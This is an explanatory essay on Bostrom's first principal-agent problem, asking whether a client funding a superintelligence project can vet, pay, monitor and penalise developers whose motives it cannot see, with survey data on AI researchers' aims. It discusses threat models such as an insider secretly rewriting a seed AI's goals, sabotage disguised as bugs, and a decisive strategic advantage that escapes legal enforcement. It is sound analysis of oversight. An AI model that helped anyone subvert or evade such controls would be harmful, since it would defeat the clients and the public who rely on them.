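# Can the client of a superintelligence project control the motives of its developers?

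## What is Bostrom's first principal–agent problem?

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf but cannot be sure that the agent will act as the principal would want. Economists have studied the problem at length in ordinary settings, such as between a company's shareholders and its managers. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) applied it to a project to build a machine far more intelligent than any person. His first principal–agent problem is that the people who build the machine may not work for the ends of whoever pays for the project. His second is that the machine, once it exists, may not work for anybody's ends. The first problem is older and more familiar, and Bostrom gave it much less space.

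Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Deep Fritz, a program that plays excellent chess, does not qualify because it can do nothing else.

### What the principal cannot see

In a 2014 commentary on Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explains principals and agents with the example of buying a house. A buyer (the principal) who has no time to view houses hires a house-hunter (the agent) to view them and negotiate. The house-hunter wants the fee and will never live in the house. The buyer cannot know how many houses he really viewed or whether the price was the best on offer. The problem arises only when the two differ in both interests and knowledge. The buyer would not need to watch an agent who wanted exactly what she wants, and she could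 refuse to pay for bad work if she could see everything he did.

Economists distinguish two kinds of ignorance on the buyer's part. Before she hires anyone, she faces a hidden motive, which leads to the problem economists call adverse selection. For example, two house-hunters may have equally good references, but one wants satisfied customers and the other wants a quick fee, and she cannot tell which is which. After the hiring, she faces hidden action, or moral hazard, as when the agent reports twenty viewings but made only six. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. With dated photographs of every house, she could detect the invented viewings, but she still wouldn't know why the agent took the job.

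Some remedies work without changing the agent's motives. Danaher mentions the classic one for companies, which is to pay managers in shares so that they gain when the owners gain. The managers may care about money as much as before, but the owners have changed how they earn it.

### The two problems side by side

Bostrom takes most of this as known and gives the economics a single endnote. On pages 127 and 128, at the head of his ninth chapter, Bostrom asks how the sponsor of a superintelligence project can ensure that the project, if it succeeds, produces a system that would realise the sponsor's goals. "Sponsor" is his word for the project's client, whoever commissions, funds or owns it and expects to benefit from it. The developer is the person, team or company that designs and trains the system. He splits his question into two parts and compares them in a short exhibit, which comes to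 this:

| | First principal–agent problem | Second principal–agent problem |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Human against human (client and developer) | Human against superintelligence (project and system) |
| Main phase | Development | Operation, and the "bootstrap" phase in which the system builds itself up |
| Remedy | Standard management techniques | New techniques |

The client can be anything from one individual to humanity as a whole. The first problem exists only where the client and the developer are different people, so a lone programmer who builds a superintelligence for herself (a case that Bostrom does not exclude) faces only the second problem. If the client is humanity, nobody in particular hires the developers, and it is hard to say who would vet them.

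Bostrom uses the term "control problem" slightly inconsistently. In the text it covers both principal–agent problems, but in the exhibit it is another name for the second alone. The rest of the chapter keeps to the narrower sense and discusses methods for confining a machine or shaping its goals. After calling the first problem a standard one, "nothing too unusual", Danaher also spends the rest of his commentary on the machine.

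Bostrom gives a sentence of examples of how the sponsor can reduce the risk that a disloyal employee sabotages or subverts the project. The sponsor can run careful background checks on key personnel, use a good version-control system (software that records who changed which line of code, and when), and have several independent monitors and auditors watch the work. In economists' terms, the background checks address hidden motive and the other two measures address hidden action, but none of them aligns the employee's interests with the sponsor's, as the managers' shares align theirs with the owners'.

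All three tools also require full access to the project. A laboratory director can read her own project's change log, but a client who has commissioned an outside company can read it only if the company agrees. If the company's leaders are themselves disloyal, they also control the background checks. The list is sensible for Bostrom's example of a disloyal employee, but he defines the first principal–agent problem more broadly.

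The safeguards could also slow the project down, because they require more staff, make staff harder to choose, hinder creativity, and stifle independent and critical thought. The last of these effects seems the most awkward, since a project that might make a fatal mistake needs people who will speak up about it. Bostrom expects these effects to be hardest on projects that have tight budgets or believe they are in a close, winner-takes-all race. Such projects may skimp on the safeguards, and he warns that the resulting failures could be catastrophic.

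### Why a failure might be final

Bostrom uses the word "catastrophic" because of what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A poker player with nearly all the chips has a similar advantage at one table, since he can lose hand after hand and the others still cannot put him out of the game. By contrast, a house-buyer with a dishonest agent loses some money, but she can then dismiss him, sue him and warn her friends.

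The lead that produces such an advantage need not look enormous beforehand. In Bostrom's example, a project takes a year to bring its system from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches a crossover point, where the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. A project with a six-month head start then finishes three months before its nearest rival reaches the crossover. For comparison, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and put the gap between the first and second power to develop each at between one and sixty months.

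Bostrom also observes that legal and economic sanctions cannot restrain an agent that has a decisive strategic advantage. He means an artificial agent, but the point seems to apply also to a person whom that agent obeys. Suppose the developers secretly change the system's goal and the client finds out only after the system has gained such an advantage. The client would have a strong legal case, but there may be no court able to enforce the judgment.

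This gives some reason to doubt that the first problem is an ordinary one. Much of ordinary management relies on the threat of later consequences, such as dismissal, prosecution, or the loss of a bonus or reputation. A developer who expects to control the most powerful system in the world has little reason to fear any of these. Background checks and audits can still work because they take place before the system is finished, but they have to work without much help from the threats that usually reinforce them.

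### From the voters to Dr. T. R. Eason

Bostrom illustrates the problem most vividly in the second endnote to chapter 9. He supposes that a majority of voters want their country to build a particular kind of superintelligence, then traces how their wish is passed down to the developers.

The voters elect a candidate who promises to carry it out. Once in power she may not keep the promise, and the voters will find it hard to make her. If she does keep it, she instructs her government to contract with a consortium from universities or industry. The officials in the responsible department may have their own views about what the country needs, and may follow the letter of her instructions while missing their spirit. If the officials are faithful, the scientific partners may still have agendas of their own. And the director of one of the participating laboratories, who may be entirely loyal, lies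 awake over a technician. She or he imagines Dr. T. R. Eason slipping into the office late one night, logging into the project's code and rewriting part of the goal system of the seed AI, the early system that will go on to improve itself. Where the goal was to "serve humanity", it is now to "serve Dr. T. R. Eason". (The name is a pun on treason.)

Everyone between the voters and the technician is an agent to the party above and a principal to the party below. The elected leader, for example, is the voters' agent and her officials' principal. Each appointment creates a new agency problem, with its own hidden motives and actions, so an honest party at one level doesn't protect against a dishonest one further down. The failures also differ in kind. The leader might break her word, which voters would at least notice eventually. The officials might keep their word in a way that defeats its purpose,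 which is much harder to prove, while Eason commits outright sabotage.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five appointments (voters to leader, leader to department, department to consortium, consortium to laboratory director, director to technician) produces a faithful agent nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that the voters get the system they asked for is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Nine in ten is too generous for the last step, because a laboratory has many technicians and one like Eason is enough to make that step fail.

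In chapter 5, Bostrom describes almost the same chain with much more confidence. He writes that the scientists and engineers who made the atomic bomb were under the control of the American military, which took direction from the government, which ultimately answered to the electorate. He is making a different point there, about how few people build a thing compared with how many may have a say in it. Still, he presents the chain in that chapter as an account of who was in charge, and in chapter 9 as a list of reasons to worry.

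The real chain may be more complicated than either version. In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's post on this chapter for her 2014 online reading group on the book, a political scientist complained that the other readers assumed AI designers would all behave in similar and benign ways. The commenter pointed out that even within one country, several security agencies compete for funds and prestige and keep secrets from one another, and some will be more careful than others. If so, the leader in Bostrom's note has several departments to instruct, each with a reason to hide things from the others as well as from her.

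### Misdirection by intention and by error

Eason acts knowingly, but a client can also end up with the wrong system without anyone betraying it. Bostrom explains this more clearly in an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), than in the book. He argues that a superintelligence should have philanthropy as its highest goal, and describes two ways it might end up without that goal. In the first, the creators decide to build the system so that it serves only "this select group of humans", meaning themselves. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal system. The result might be a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories or, more subtly, a false utopia, a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

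Both are cases of misdirected development, the building of a system that serves ends other than the intended ones. Bostrom's safeguards work much better against the first kind. In the second, every member of the well-meaning team would pass a background check. Version control would show who wrote the mistaken line, but auditors can recognize the mistake only if they know what the correct line looks like, and they may not know this any better than the programmers do.

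Deliberate changes and blunders are also hard to tell apart from outside, since both can leave the same code behind. In another of the book's notes, Bostrom remarks that even human hackers can write small, innocent-looking programs that do something completely unexpected, citing the winners of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, in which people compete to write programs that are hard to understand. A saboteur with that skill could make a deliberate change look like a bug.

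The two problems are also connected because progress in controlling the machine raises the reward for disloyalty among the people who build it. Eason's edit is worth making only if the system will do what its goal system specifies. While nobody knows how to ensure that, a traitor who rewrites the goal takes much the same risk as everyone else, that the system will pursue something he didn't intend. Once the project has solved the second principal–agent problem, the system will pursue the goal he wrote.

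Bostrom also judges failure by different standards in the essay and the book. In the essay, the standard is the good of humanity, and the client is a possible culprit, since Bostrom warns in another passage against a system that serves some small group, "such as its own creators or those who commissioned it". In the book's account of the first problem, the standard is what the client wants, and the client is the one at risk. A system that faithfully served a selfish client would succeed by the book's standard but fail by the essay's.

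### What the claim comes to

In "Two agency problems", Bostrom writes of scientists and programmers who may not act in the sponsor's best interest, of a disloyal employee and, in the note, of people with their own views or agendas, but he doesn't sort developers by motive. A reader could add a division between developers who want gain, those who want to make the discovery and those who want to benefit humanity. This is useful because each kind would stop serving a client in different circumstances. Someone who wants money may leave, or sell secrets, when a rival offers more. A scientist may resist an order to stop just when the work gets interesting. A developer devoted to the good of humanity might be the most reliable of all until he or she concludes that the client doesn't share that aim. The division omits other motives, such as fear. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the book that many of the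 Manhattan Project's scientists gave fear of a German bomb as their main reason for taking part.

Bostrom writes in the exhibit that "Standard management techniques apply" to the first problem. This could mean only that such techniques can be used on developers, which nobody need dispute, since an employer can check the background of an AI researcher much as a bank checks that of a cashier. Bostrom may have meant little more. In the text beside the exhibit, he allows that the problem could pose significant challenges, even though people have many ways of dealing with its everyday forms. A client would want to rely on the stronger claim that these techniques are enough to keep developers working for the client's ends, even when the developers understand the system far better than the client does and the client may have no chance to correct a mistake.

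## What do the people building advanced AI want?

Whether ordinary management can keep developers working toward a client's ends depends partly on what the developers want. In an interview for The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*, Bostrom hoped that research on controlling a superintelligence would be done by people with "the greater good at heart", as opposed to those who want to "make a quick buck or have some partisan interest". He didn't mention curiosity, which may be as common as any of these motives.

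### Money

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's pay in shares that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of about 4,000.

The pay a developer accepts is weak evidence of their motives. Suppose one engineer would do the work for $200,000 and another would leave if a rival offered one per cent more. The company may well pay them the same. A client who sees their pay can infer only that it was enough for each engineer, not the least each would have accepted.

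Refused offers are more informative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. His account suggests that something other than money kept them, though he had an obvious interest in giving it, and several OpenAI researchers did move to Meta that summer. Those who stayed also held OpenAI shares, and anyone who expected the shares to multiply in value could have turned Meta down for financial reasons alone.

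Some founders have promised to give away much of their wealth. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's fortune, in 2024. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that he held no equity in OpenAI and did the work because he loved it.

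These pledges are fairly weak evidence against the crudest account of the founders, that they want money to spend on themselves. A founder with $5 billion who gives away 80 per cent still has $1 billion left, and donors can usually break a pledge without penalty. Large donors also decide which causes get the money, so a founder who wanted influence more than comfort might make the same pledge.

### Curiosity

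The best-known admission of scientific interest as a motive comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI rests. According to a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people, and Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

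This deserves more weight than most statements of motive because it doesn't flatter Hinton. People often claim to be working for humanity when they aren't, but it is hard to see why anyone would falsely claim that the pleasure of discovery led them to ignore a danger. Still, it is only one person's remark, made when he thought human-level AI was decades away. In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, so the motive he described in 2015 evidently did not determine everything he did later.

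The economist Scott Stern tried to put a price on the same motive in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Comparing salaries across scientists doesn't work, because the most able tend to get both the highest pay and the most freedom. Stern instead collected job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral research. Many had several offers at once, so he could compare offers to the same person. In these comparisons, employers who let their scientists pursue and publish their own research offered roughly a quarter less than employers who did not, a difference that depended on comparing offers this way.

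So scientists do seem to value science for its own sake, and employers who let them pursue it can pay less. But part of the pay cut may be an investment, since publishing builds a reputation that can lead to better-paid work later. Stern's biologists had to give up pay to get freedom, but the best AI researchers largely avoid that choice, because a leading AI company can offer them very high pay together with the most powerful computers and the most interesting problems in the field. A researcher who wants money and one who wants discoveries may therefore apply to the same company, so we can't tell them apart by their choice of employer.

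What AI researchers publish also provides some evidence of what they want. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues recorded the values expressed in prominent papers. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they found that values related to the technical performance of systems were overwhelmingly predominant. This is consistent with researchers caring mainly about making systems work, but also with researchers having various private aims and emphasising performance because they know reviewers favour better scores.

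### The good of humanity

Most of the evidence for this motive is what projects say about themselves. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the first systematic collection of these statements in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He tried to find every active project that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. He searched eleven technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries.

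Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the survey with more sources, adding Crunchbase (a company database), GitHub (a code-sharing site) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had published any visible update in the past three years, and they excluded work on deep learning (the method behind most current AI) unless the project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They found 72 active projects in 2020. They also found that at least 70 had been active in 2017, many of which Baum had missed.

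They classified each project's goals using only explicit statements by the project or its team, giving the most weight to statements by its leaders. They ignored the surrounding context and anything said by a parent company. A "humanitarian" goal was to benefit humanity as a whole, including by curing disease or ending poverty. An "intellectualist" goal was to advance knowledge or to achieve AGI as an intellectual feat, and a "profit" goal was to make money for the builders. A project could have several goals, so the columns below add up to more than the number of projects.

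| Stated goal | Baum's original 45 projects, reclassified | 70 projects active in 2017 | 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ecocentric (natural ecosystems) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Better searching accounts for most of the apparent shift from intellectual to humanitarian goals. The first two columns describe the same year, but intellectual goals lead in the first and humanitarian goals lead in the second. The new sources turned up many small companies, and companies tend to say they are working for humanity, while academics tend to say they are working for knowledge. In 2020, 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated humanitarian goals, and 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectual ones.

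The profit row is hard to believe. Only three projects (AGi3, Curious AI and Xephor Solutions) said they wanted to make money, although 45 belonged to for-profit corporations. Fitzgerald and colleagues think the true number may well be higher, noting that some companies talked about selling AGI as a product or business solution without naming profit as a goal. They also allow that a company might sell things to pay for some other aim. Three corporate projects, GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM, explicitly rejected profit.

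Any company can easily publish a noble mission statement, and one with purely commercial aims has as much reason to do so as any other. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of sincerely humanitarian companies announce a humanitarian goal, and 55 per cent of the rest do too. A client who initially thought a company equally likely to be sincere or not should raise the probability that it is sincere from 50 per cent to about 52 after reading its announcement. The statements of the three companies that rejected profit may be slightly stronger evidence, since rejecting profit could put off investors.

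A project's stated goals are also not quite the same as what its builders want for themselves. The definition of a stated goal covered what a project hoped to accomplish with its AGI and what goals it meant to program into the AGI. A team could sincerely intend to build a machine that serves humanity, but do the work because it pays well, and might leave if the pay stopped.

The counts also give every project equal weight. Of the 72 projects in 2020, 30 had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, while the largest were more than 100 times the size of the smallest. A client interested in who might build a superintelligence would care far more about the aims of OpenAI and DeepMind, both in the survey, than about those of a few enthusiasts on GitHub. The counts are old, too. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI did not exist in 2020, and the institute does not seem to have repeated the survey since.

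### What researchers say when asked

Surveys of individual researchers avoid some of these problems, because respondents have no investors to please. The largest recent one, from University College London, is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4.3 per cent of the number invited. The paper gives a higher response rate, 7.6 per cent, because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Although the paper was published in 2026, the replies date from June and July 2024.

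Respondents were not asked about their own motives, but some of their answers come close to addressing them. A majority thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. When asked how governments should change their funding, respondents clearly preferred healthcare and education to military AI. An earlier report on the same replies, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science research.

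In answer to an open question about what worried them most, 3.2 per cent of respondents named profit-driven development and 3.9 per cent named the concentration of power in a few hands. One complained that AI is in the hands of "people who are only interested in money and power". These percentages are small partly because respondents were asked for a single worry, so they don't show that everyone else trusts the industry's leaders.

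About 77 per cent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. This would be a serious weakness if company researchers held very different values, but the two groups seem to agree on at least one point. When O’Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text or images, 47 per cent of academics said yes, as did 43 per cent of industry researchers, whose employers would need that permission. However, company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

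In a smaller survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked 475 of its members more directly about their aims. According to the UCL paper, 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent prioritised pursuing AGI directly. The result is striking given how much money is going into AGI, but few people would say that they are against an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone who prioritises it might still join a company that is racing towards AGI.

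In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists with a response rate of about 8 per cent, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share who were simply positive. Many AI scientists therefore seem to be working on something they consider risky. Curiosity like Hinton's would explain that, and so would a good salary or a belief that the benefits justify the risks.

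With response rates this low, even the findings about groups depend on the assumption that people who ignored the email think roughly like those who replied. Two thirds of the 4,260 UCL respondents agreed that creators should be held responsible. That is about 2,840 people, or 3 per cent of those invited. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if all those who didn't answer disagreed, to nearly 99 per cent, if they all agreed. It is presumably much closer to two thirds than to either extreme, but only if the assumption holds, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection.

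### Power, rivals and successors

Earlier writers on AGI had suggested that builders might have two other motives, military advantage and personal benefit, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found no project that stated either. This is very weak evidence that no project seeks power, because anyone who wanted to dominate the world would have good reason not to say so publicly. Private papers can reveal more, as those of OpenAI's founders did when they came out in Musk v. OpenAI, but outsiders rarely get to read them.

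The evidence about national advantage is a little better, since outsiders can trace funding and partnerships. Nine of the 72 projects in 2020 had visible military connections, mostly through grants for basic research, and eight of those nine stated intellectual goals. Six of the nine projects with a Chinese lead or partner also involved the United States, which looked more like cooperation than a race. But some leaders of AI companies now argue openly for national or allied advantage. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI and delay its adversaries' access to the technology. His stated reason was to defend democracy, so in his case the pursuit of allied advantage overlaps with the good of humanity, as well as with the interests of his company, which sells AI to democracies.

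Fear of a worse rival is harder to classify because it can lead people to build something they would rather nobody built. In the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic calls its work a calculated bet and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. The argument could be correct, but any developer can make it about its rivals, and a client would find it hard to tell whether a developer believed it or was using it as an excuse. It may also make a developer hard to stop, since a company that builds only because its rivals are building has a reason to ignore a client's order to pause unless they pause too. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Armstrong and colleagues in which the risk from AGI rises as projects more strongly prefer their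 own AGI to anyone else's.

A few people want AI to succeed humanity, or at least don't mind if it does. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for this handover and not fear it. Five projects in 2020 had what the survey calls transhumanist goals, meaning they aimed to build AGI to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. This category is wider than Sutton's view, since many transhumanists hope to be among the advanced beings, so at most five of the surveyed projects openly wanted a successor. A developer who wants or would accept a successor could be among the worst choices for a client who wants people to stay in charge, even if that developer is honest, unpaid and devoted to the work.

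It isn't clear which of these motives a client should fear most. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes an early study in which AGI experts reached no consensus when they estimated the chance of a harmful outcome if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the United States military or a company focused on profit.

### From the group to the individual

AI researchers probably do not share a single aim. Many worry about the risks of what they are building, and many seem uneasy about how much the industry decides. If they resemble the biologists Stern studied, quite a few would give up some pay for freedom to do science. Companies and universities describe their purposes differently, but there is much weaker evidence that the people inside them want different things.

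We can infer little about a particular developer from any of this. Most people have several motives at once, and those motives usually favor the same action. A researcher at a leading laboratory may be well paid, fascinated by the problem and convinced that the result will cure diseases, and all three give her reason to train the next model. Even ten years of excellent work would not show which matters most to her. That would become clear only if the motives conflicted, for example if the client ordered her to stop a month before a breakthrough, and she might not know beforehand what she would do.

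Even a reliable figure for the whole group would be of limited use in judging a particular team. If a client chose ten people at random from the society members who answered the question about priorities, the chance that all ten would put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of AGI is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7 per cent. Real teams aren't chosen at random, and the 23 per cent who would put AGI first are presumably the most likely to apply to a company that exists to build it.

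## How can a client control a developer whose motives it cannot see?

A client can influence developers without knowing what they want. It can choose them carefully, tie their pay to results, monitor their work and threaten penalties. It can also ask them to stake something they will lose if they cheat, which economists call bonding. Shareholders use all five methods on managers. These methods are a natural starting point for a client commissioning a superintelligence, although some rely on conditions that may not hold in such a project.

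Every method of controlling the developer costs something. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) divide the cost of relying on an agent into three parts. The monitoring cost is what the principal spends to keep the agent acting in the principal's interests, through budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. The bonding cost is what the agent spends to guarantee that he won't harm the principal, or that he will compensate it if he does. The residual loss is the harm from disloyalty that remains despite the monitoring and bonding.

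Suppose a client spends $2 million on auditors for a training run, and the developer spends $1 million on record-keeping solely to reassure the client. The developer's staff still use some of the computers for their own experiments, which makes the finished system worth $4 million less to the client. This residual loss brings the total agency cost to $7 million. If another $2 million of auditing would recover only $1 million of computing time, the client should not buy it, so tolerating a little disloyalty is sensible in ordinary business. The calculation changes if the residual loss includes a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone takes a system worth $1 trillion, because that chance alone has an expected cost of $1 billion.

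Jensen and Meckling also describe a firm as a web of contracts among individuals whose aims conflict. They compare its behaviour to that of a market and warn against thinking of it as a person with intentions. If they are right, a client that hires a company faces many hidden motives, because the company's managers, researchers and technicians each have their own.

### Choosing whom to appoint

Even an imperfect background check helps. If one applicant in a hundred would betray the client, a company that hires 500 people without checking them takes on about five traitors. A check that catches nine in ten of them reduces the expected number to about a half, which is still worrying if one traitor is enough to do serious harm. Nine in ten is optimistic, because checks can turn up debts, lies on a CV or contacts with a foreign intelligence service, but they will miss someone who has never done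 anything wrong and decides to betray the client two years after joining.

A client can also learn about applicants' motives by offering them a choice of jobs. It might offer $200,000 a year to work on whatever it directs, or $100,000 to work on whatever the researcher likes. Anyone who takes the second job values freedom at more than $100,000 a year. But the people who take it are also the ones who would most dislike an order to change course.

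Accepting a low salary with no freedom doesn't prove that a developer believes in the project, because someone who plans to steal the system wouldn't mind the low salary either. The test puts off people who want an ordinary well-paid job, and most of them are harmless.

### When honesty pays

A short calculation gives an idea of how much a client can expect from combining penalties with monitoring. A developer earns w if he does the work honestly. If he cheats, for example by secretly changing the system's goals, he gains a further G unless the client catches him. The client catches him with probability p, and then he loses his pay, gains nothing from cheating and pays a penalty L.

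Honesty earns him w. Cheating earns him w + G with probability 1 − p and costs him L with probability p, which averages out at (1 − p)(w + G) − pL. He stays honest if w is at least as large as this, which rearranges to

G ≤ p(w + L)/(1 − p)

With pay of $1 million, a penalty of $9 million and an even chance of detection, the right-hand side is $10 million. A developer who could gain less than that by cheating will stay honest, even if he cares about nothing except money. The limit rises steeply as detection gets close to certain:

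| Chance of catching him | Largest gain he will turn down |
|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million |
| 90% | $90 million |
| 99% | $990 million |
| 99.9% | $9.99 billion |

Control of a superintelligence would presumably be worth at least $10 billion to whoever had it. To deter a theft of that size with the same pay and penalty, the client must catch the thief with a probability of at least 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. If detection stays at 50 per cent, pay and penalty together must total $10 billion, and hardly any engineer has that much to lose. A prison sentence counts towards L, but a court can impose only a limited sentence.

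The calculation is too pessimistic about people in general, since many would refuse to cheat for any sum, and a cautious person would turn down a gamble that looks good on average. But a client that can't see motives has to plan for a developer who is neither cautious nor principled. The calculation is also too optimistic in one respect, because the w that a developer loses is only the pay he couldn't get elsewhere. For an AI researcher with other job offers, that may be close to nothing unless those employers learn that he cheated.

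To catch 99.9 per cent of offenders, auditors must treat weak signs as suspicious. If they wrongly flag one honest employee in a hundred, a company with 1,000 employees will accuse about ten innocent people, who will also face the $9 million penalty. Sensible applicants will want more pay for taking that risk, or will work elsewhere.

A bond is a penalty that the developer hands over beforehand, so the client needn't sue him for it. It also screens out some dishonest developers. An honest developer who stakes $9 million expects to get it back, while someone who plans a $2 million theft and expects even odds of detection would lose millions of dollars on average, so he is better off staying honest or staying away. The bond doesn't deter someone who hopes to gain $10 billion, because he would gladly risk $9 million for it.

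### Catching the developer in time

Every penalty in the calculation needs somebody who can impose it. Jensen and Meckling note that the state uses its police powers to enforce contracts and collect damages. A client in ordinary business can take this enforcement for granted, but the state may be unable to enforce a contract against a developer whose finished system gives him what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

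Auditors might have, for example, a 50 per cent chance of finding a secret change before the system is finished. If they miss it, somebody is almost certain (99.8 per cent) to notice during the following year, when the system starts to favour one person. The overall chance of detection is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.998, or 99.9 per cent. An embezzler facing these odds will turn down anything up to about $10 billion, because the police can arrest him next year as easily as today. If nobody can arrest the developer next year, only the 50 per cent chance of being caught before the system is finished deters him. He will turn down only $10 million, a thousandth as much, even though the auditors are equally good in both cases.

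Shares that an employee can't sell for four years fail for the same reason, as do bonuses that he must return if the accounts turn out to be false. A client that fears such a developer should spend its money on checks before each step it can't reverse, even if later checks would be cheaper and more accurate. The client also has to know which step is the last one it can reverse, and the developer is likely to know this better.

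### Paying for what the client can measure

A client who cannot see developers' motives might tie their pay to results, which gives lazy and greedy developers the same reason to deliver. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why this can backfire when a job has several parts and whoever is paying can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils test answers in 1989 to improve her own rating.

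A client can measure how well an AI system performs on a set of tasks and whether it is ready on time, but it is much harder to measure how carefully its developers looked for ways the system might go wrong.

Suppose a developer is happy to do ten units of work for a fixed wage, divided between capability, which the client can measure, and safety, which it can't. The system's value to the client, in millions of dollars, is the units of capability work multiplied by the units of safety work. On a fixed wage the developer doesn't mind how he divides his work, so he splits it evenly when the client asks him to, and the system is worth 5 × 5, or $25 million. If the client then offers him $10,000 for each unit of capability work, as measured by tests, he moves all ten units to capability and adds two more. He earns $120,000 for a system that does very well on the tests but is worth 12 × 0, or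 nothing, to the client.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this for a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor finds an hour of either kind of work equally tiring, the best contract of the type they study pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if he doesn't mind risk. They have to assume that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for AI researchers, many of whom enjoy their work.

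They also work out how large the bonus should be when a developer does some unmeasured work anyway. If measurement is accurate, or the developer doesn't mind risk, their formula reduces to

bonus = B₁ − kB₂

Here B₁ is what one more unit of measured work is worth to the client, B₂ is what one more unit of unmeasured work is worth, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 4, B₂ is 6 and each extra unit of capability work displaces half a unit of safety work, the best bonus is 4 − 3 = 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the result is −2, and the client should pay no bonus. But k can be negative if safety work makes capability work easier, for example by exposing faults that would have slowed the project down. A bonus for capability would then also increase safety work. The case against bonuses therefore depends on whether the two kinds of work compete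 for the developer's time. I expect them to compete in a project that is short of time, at least near the end.

Where performance is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend using rules in place of bonuses. An employer can safely give a salesperson on commission more freedom to run personal errands during working hours than an office worker on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to get back to work. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one employee gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest. An AI company could pay its capability team by results and its safety team a fixed wage. This helps only if safety work can be separated from capability work, because if safety depends on hundreds of small choices by the people who train the system, another team can't make those choices for them.

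Shares are better than bonuses in one way: their value should depend on the company's long-run performance, not only on this year's test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain pay in fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own the long-run value of their restaurants, keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of restaurants that the chain owns typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profits. But a shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth. Suppose a researcher with $10 million in shares can rush out a system that is equally likely to triple the company's value or to cause a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. If he counts only his shares, he gains $5 million on average by rushing it.

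### Who really decides

Everyone would recognise tampering with a system's goals as an offence. But many decisions in a research project are harder to judge, because the client may not know which choice is right even if it can watch the developer make it.

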